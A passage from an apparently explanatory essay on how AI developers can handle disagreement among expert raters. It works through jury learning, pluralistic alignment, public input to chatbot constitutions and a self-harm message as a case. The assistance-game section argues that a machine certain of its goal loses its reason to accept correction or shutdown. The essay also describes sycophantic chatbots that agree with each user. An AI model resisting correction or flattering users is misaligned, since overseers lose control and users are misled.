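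A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed discussion, belonged to a social group rather than scattered individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The evidence so far comes from a computer simulation, in which the constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith. The simulation can't show whether a real committee could tell a dispute about values from one about facts.

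### Scoring the system under every serious definition

A developer can also leave the choice open during testing by scoring the same predictions against each definition, as Dutta and colleagues did for a sepsis alert, using three definitions. This is most useful to someone choosing between two systems. The buyer can choose a system that does better under every definition without settling the dispute, but has to decide which definition matters if the ranking changes from one to another.

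The ranking of systems can change a lot depending on how their scoring treats disagreement among labellers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 competition to detect sexism in tweets, for which six people labelled each tweet. The team that came first when the organisers scored entries against the majority label came only 14th to 16th when they scored against the full split of labels.

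An average over definitions or groups can hide serious errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps these two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group but right about the whole population, where 50% prefer A. A useful report therefore gives the result for each definition or group separately.

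Collecting more data won't narrow a range of scores across definitions, as it would a margin of error. The range also depends on which definitions the developer considers serious. It makes a system look dependable to leave out a definition it scores badly under, and adding an implausible definition makes every system look bad. Developers can limit this by publishing their list of definitions before they see the results. They should also report the number of cases under each definition, since it affects positive predictive value.

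### Reducing the disagreement first

Fuller cases and clearer instructions can remove some disagreement before training starts. Autenrieth's experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people rate items separately, see the group's results and then rate again. In the first round, 23 experts agreed on 29 of the 48 principles. For the next round, Autenrieth gave six of the disputed principles clearer wording and concrete examples, and the experts then agreed on two of them. Across the study, 87.8% of individual ratings didn't change. Only 17 experts took part in the later round, so some of the new agreement could be due to who dropped out.

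Breaking up a vague question helped in a different way. Fewer than half of the experts gave top marks to the principle that AI should attend to learners' emotional well-being. Autenrieth then offered them specific options for emotional support. One expert wanted AI to provide it directly, eight wanted AI to recognise stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both were important, depending on the context. The experts still disagreed, but 16 of the 17 wanted referral to be at least part of the support.

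Discussion among raters could go further, but Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion can make raters conform to the group, so that their labels no longer record independent professional judgment. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues also doubt that an adjudicator could settle the psychiatrists' disagreements, because adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find.

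An unclear rating scale probably caused part of the disagreement, so the target may be less disputed than it appears. Raters could grade alone, discuss their grades, then grade alone again and give a reason for each change. The developer should accept changes that correct a mistake, such as when a psychiatrist notices a sentence they had overlooked. If a psychiatrist only gave in to a senior colleague, the developer should keep the original grade, because the change adds no information about the reply.

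Jafari and colleagues also suggest measuring reliability separately for each quality, such as empathy or correctness, and averaging grades only for qualities with adequate reliability. None of their eight qualities would clearly be reliable enough, even with all three psychiatrists' grades averaged.

### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

Training on the share of raters who chose each label preserves how many people disagree, but not who they are. A rater model predicts each person's label separately. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, use such predictions to make decisions:

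1. They train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts how a viewer would rate a film.
2. A moderator decides who should sit on a jury, such as six men and six women, with a set number from each ethnic group.
3. The system draws raters who fit those seats, predicts their votes, repeats this with other raters who fit, and reports a typical verdict.

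If a model predicts how each rater would label a comment, a moderator can change whose views count without collecting new labels. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries of raters to detect toxic comments, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

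The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better. Jury learning also gives a great deal of power to whoever assigns the seats. And because the model only predicts what each juror would decide, jurors have no chance to hear one another's arguments and change their minds.

More recent tests have found smaller benefits. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments were sexist. They trained two language models in three ways: on the majority label, on the share of votes, and on each person's label separately. All three methods predicted the majority about equally well. The predicted share of "sexist" votes differed from the real share by an average of 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with vote shares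 and 23.5 with individual labels.

Training on shares generally brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on comments that divided them, but further away on comments where they were unanimous. A model can produce this pattern just by being less confident about everything. None of the models was good at identifying the disputed comments. Their AUROCs were 0.58 to 0.67, compared with about 0.59 for a simple method based on word counts. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, did no better (0.54 to 0.62). A developer who wants to send only the disputed cases to a person can't yet rely on a model to find them.

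Language models can sometimes imitate individual raters from examples of their past labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a competition on learning from disagreement, and combining the predictions gave a competitive estimate of how raters would split. But *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks and found that the kind of reasoning that models learn from problems with checkable answers made them worse at predicting disagreement. Perhaps practice on such problems teaches a model to look for one right answer even when raters disagree. Simple step-by-step prompting improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback.

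### Showing several answers or letting users steer

Developers can also leave some of the choice to users. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect different views. Suppose someone asks whether a city should have more car-free streets.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the full range of reasonable answers |
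| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does |

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested the first form with 1,208 Americans. Participants wrote their own views on subjects such as politics, religion and family, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

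The models covered 35% to 41% of the views. Covering exactly one view per question would have scored 17%, and taking the best answer for each group from all eight models would have scored 69%. Models that people rated as more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41, but this could easily be chance because the comparison included only seven models. Still, an answer can look neutral because it takes a bland middle position and leaves out the other views.

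Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen range of answers can create false balance by presenting a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. Letting users steer a model toward a perspective also requires limits, because some users would choose hateful ones.

It can also be hard to tell whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models followed different organisations' policies when making decisions. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though some followed the policy much more closely than others in their decision process. A clinic that checked only its chatbot's final answers could miss that the chatbot had reached them using priorities other than the clinic's.

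A model that covers many views can also start to cover fewer once it learns what the user thinks, and *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that this drop was systematic. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, explain why tests that pool many conversations can miss this. If a chatbot agrees with every user, its pooled answers look as varied as the users' views, even though each user hears only their own. They argue that a chatbot should point out reasonable opposing views, and should change its position because of a new argument, not because the user is annoyed.

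### Leaving the system uncertain about its goal

In an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others developed in the 2010s, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the goal from what the person says and does. Let $U$ be the benefit of an action, with 0 for doing nothing. If the machine is unsure of $U$, it can act and get the average benefit $E[U]$, do nothing and get 0, or let the person decide. A person who knows $U$ will allow the action only when it helps, so

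$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

While a machine is uncertain about its goal, letting the person decide is at least as good as the alternatives, apart from the effort of asking. This gives the machine a reason to accept correction or let someone switch it off. That reason disappears once the machine is certain, even if it is certain of the wrong goal.

The case for this approach is mostly theoretical, and it assumes the person being asked knows the answer. A chatbot can ask a user about her circumstances, but her answers won't settle how psychiatrists should weigh them. Suppose 20% of people who send a certain message are in danger, and half of those will say so if asked. A crisis reply is worth 10 to someone in danger and 4 to anyone else. An ordinary supportive reply is worth 10 to someone who isn't in danger. The table shows the average value of three policies, depending on how bad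 it is to give an ordinary reply to someone in danger.

| Policy | If a missed danger scores 0 | If a missed danger scores −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always send the crisis reply | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Always send the ordinary reply | 8.0 | −12.0 |
| Ask, then choose | 9.0 | −1.0 |

Both columns use the same facts, but the best response depends on the score for a missed danger. The chatbot should ask if that score is 0, and send everyone the crisis reply if it is −100.

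A system could also hand the decision to a professional. Jafari and colleagues recommend this where experts disagree most, and Beltoft and colleagues list it as one way to handle a contested provision. Since models are bad at identifying individual disputed cases, a developer might have to send reviewers every message on a topic such as suicide. That could require a large staff, and each reviewer would still apply their own standard.

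### One message about self-harm

A user might tell a chatbot that she has had a terrible week and has gone back to her "old way of coping", and ask it not to give her a hotline number. She may mean self-harm, but she could also mean drinking or skipping meals.

Of the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, A would probably want a safe reply that suggests professional help. B would probably want a reply warm enough to keep the user talking, and C would probably want one that reminds her she is talking to an AI.

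| Response to the dispute | What it would mean for this message |
|---|---|
| Publish one definition | Follow the rule, which might require a hotline number despite her request |
| Score under every definition | Look for a reply that A, B and C would all accept |
| Reduce the disagreement | Ask the psychiatrists again with details such as her age and what she means by coping |
| Train on majority opinion | Probably leave out the AI reminder, since only C insists on it |
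| Use a jury weighted towards C's outlook | Include the reminder |
| Show several answers | Offer several kinds of help |
| Let the user steer | Leave out the hotline number, within a safety limit |
| Keep the goal uncertain | Ask what she means and whether she is safe, or bring in a person |

The approaches conflict most over the hotline number. A strict rule would include it, steering would leave it out, and an uncertain system might ask a question before deciding. The choice to include the AI reminder depends on whether the developer follows most of the psychiatrists or gives extra weight to C.

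Some forms of pluralism are a poor fit for this message. A summary of professional disagreements would be little use to someone in distress, although a choice between talking to a friend, a doctor or a text service might help. A model trained for distributional pluralism would include the reminder in about one reply in three, so whether she saw it would depend on chance.

Developers could score candidate replies against all three outlooks and might find one that avoids most of the conflict. That reply could be warm, ask what she means and whether she is safe tonight, briefly remind her that she is talking to an AI, and offer help other than a hotline. All three psychiatrists might accept it, even if B found the reminder a little cold.

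The decision is harder if she replies that she is fine and repeats her request. She may be telling the truth, but the chatbot can't check. Jafari and colleagues point out that referring people elsewhere too readily can cut off support for those with little access to professional care, while referring them too rarely can fail someone in acute crisis. More questions might only annoy her, so the developer needs a rule for when a risk of serious injury overrides a user's request. Within that limit, she could reasonably choose how the chatbot talks to her.

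### Who decides?

Psychiatrists have relevant expertise, but so may people who have harmed themselves, their families and peer-support workers. Developers have tried asking the general public.

For Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 US adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. They then scored each principle by multiplying the share who agreed with it in each group:

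$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree in group 1}) \times P(\text{agree in group 2}).$$

The researchers used only the principles that scored about 0.72 or higher. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles.

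*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That criticism is only partly fair, because a principle can have a clear majority and still be left out. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed with a principle, it would score only 0.57, too low for the researchers to include it. When the groups agree equally, a principle needs the support of about 85% of each. The drawback is that dropping the most disputed principles leaves open what the model should do about them.

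OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible replies to sensitive prompts, and had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec. People and the model disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

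OpenAI looked for changes that many participants would support and left their disagreements for future research. For one conversation, researchers read the participants' comments and inferred that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method for proposing changes missed this, so it might also have missed what mattered to participants in a message about an "old way of coping".

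Neither experiment gave the public the final decision. OpenAI's staff chose which changes to adopt and didn't check the final wording with participants. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's later 79-page constitution for not mentioning the company's experiment with public input. Beltoft and colleagues argue that a developer should state how much power participants have, because asking for advice is different from accepting a binding vote.

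### Does keeping disagreement also keep mistakes?

A developer who keeps every minority label will keep some that are simply wrong. Suppose three raters would all agree on 1,000 cases, but each clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. The number of cases that appear disputed is

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.95^3) \approx 143.$$

If each rater judges every case twice and the developer keeps only dissent that a rater repeats, about seven of these false disputes remain, provided the slips are independent. This doubles the number of judgments, but a developer could save money by repeating only the cases where raters disagreed.

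Asking a rater the same question again won't catch a doctor who always misremembers a drug dose, so the developer also needs raters' reasons and should correct a label when its reason rests on a factual error. Beltoft and colleagues require a dissenting view to be shared by a social group. That would remove more errors but could also exclude a careful person with an unusual view.

### A chatbot must still send one reply

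Developers who preserve the disagreement among experts still have to choose what the system does, such as whether a reply includes a hotline number or whether an alert fires. Having the system ask the user a question is also a choice, and it takes time that a user in danger may not have.

But the developer can make this choice later, after learning more about who will use the system and why. A crisis service could give more weight to psychiatrists who put safety first, while a service for people who distrust doctors could favour those who want to keep the user talking. Jafari and colleagues note that this works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which can't distinguish a curious user from one in crisis. Its developer has to choose one default for both. If the developer has kept the original labels and reasons, they can see who objected to that default and change it without asking every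 psychiatrist again.
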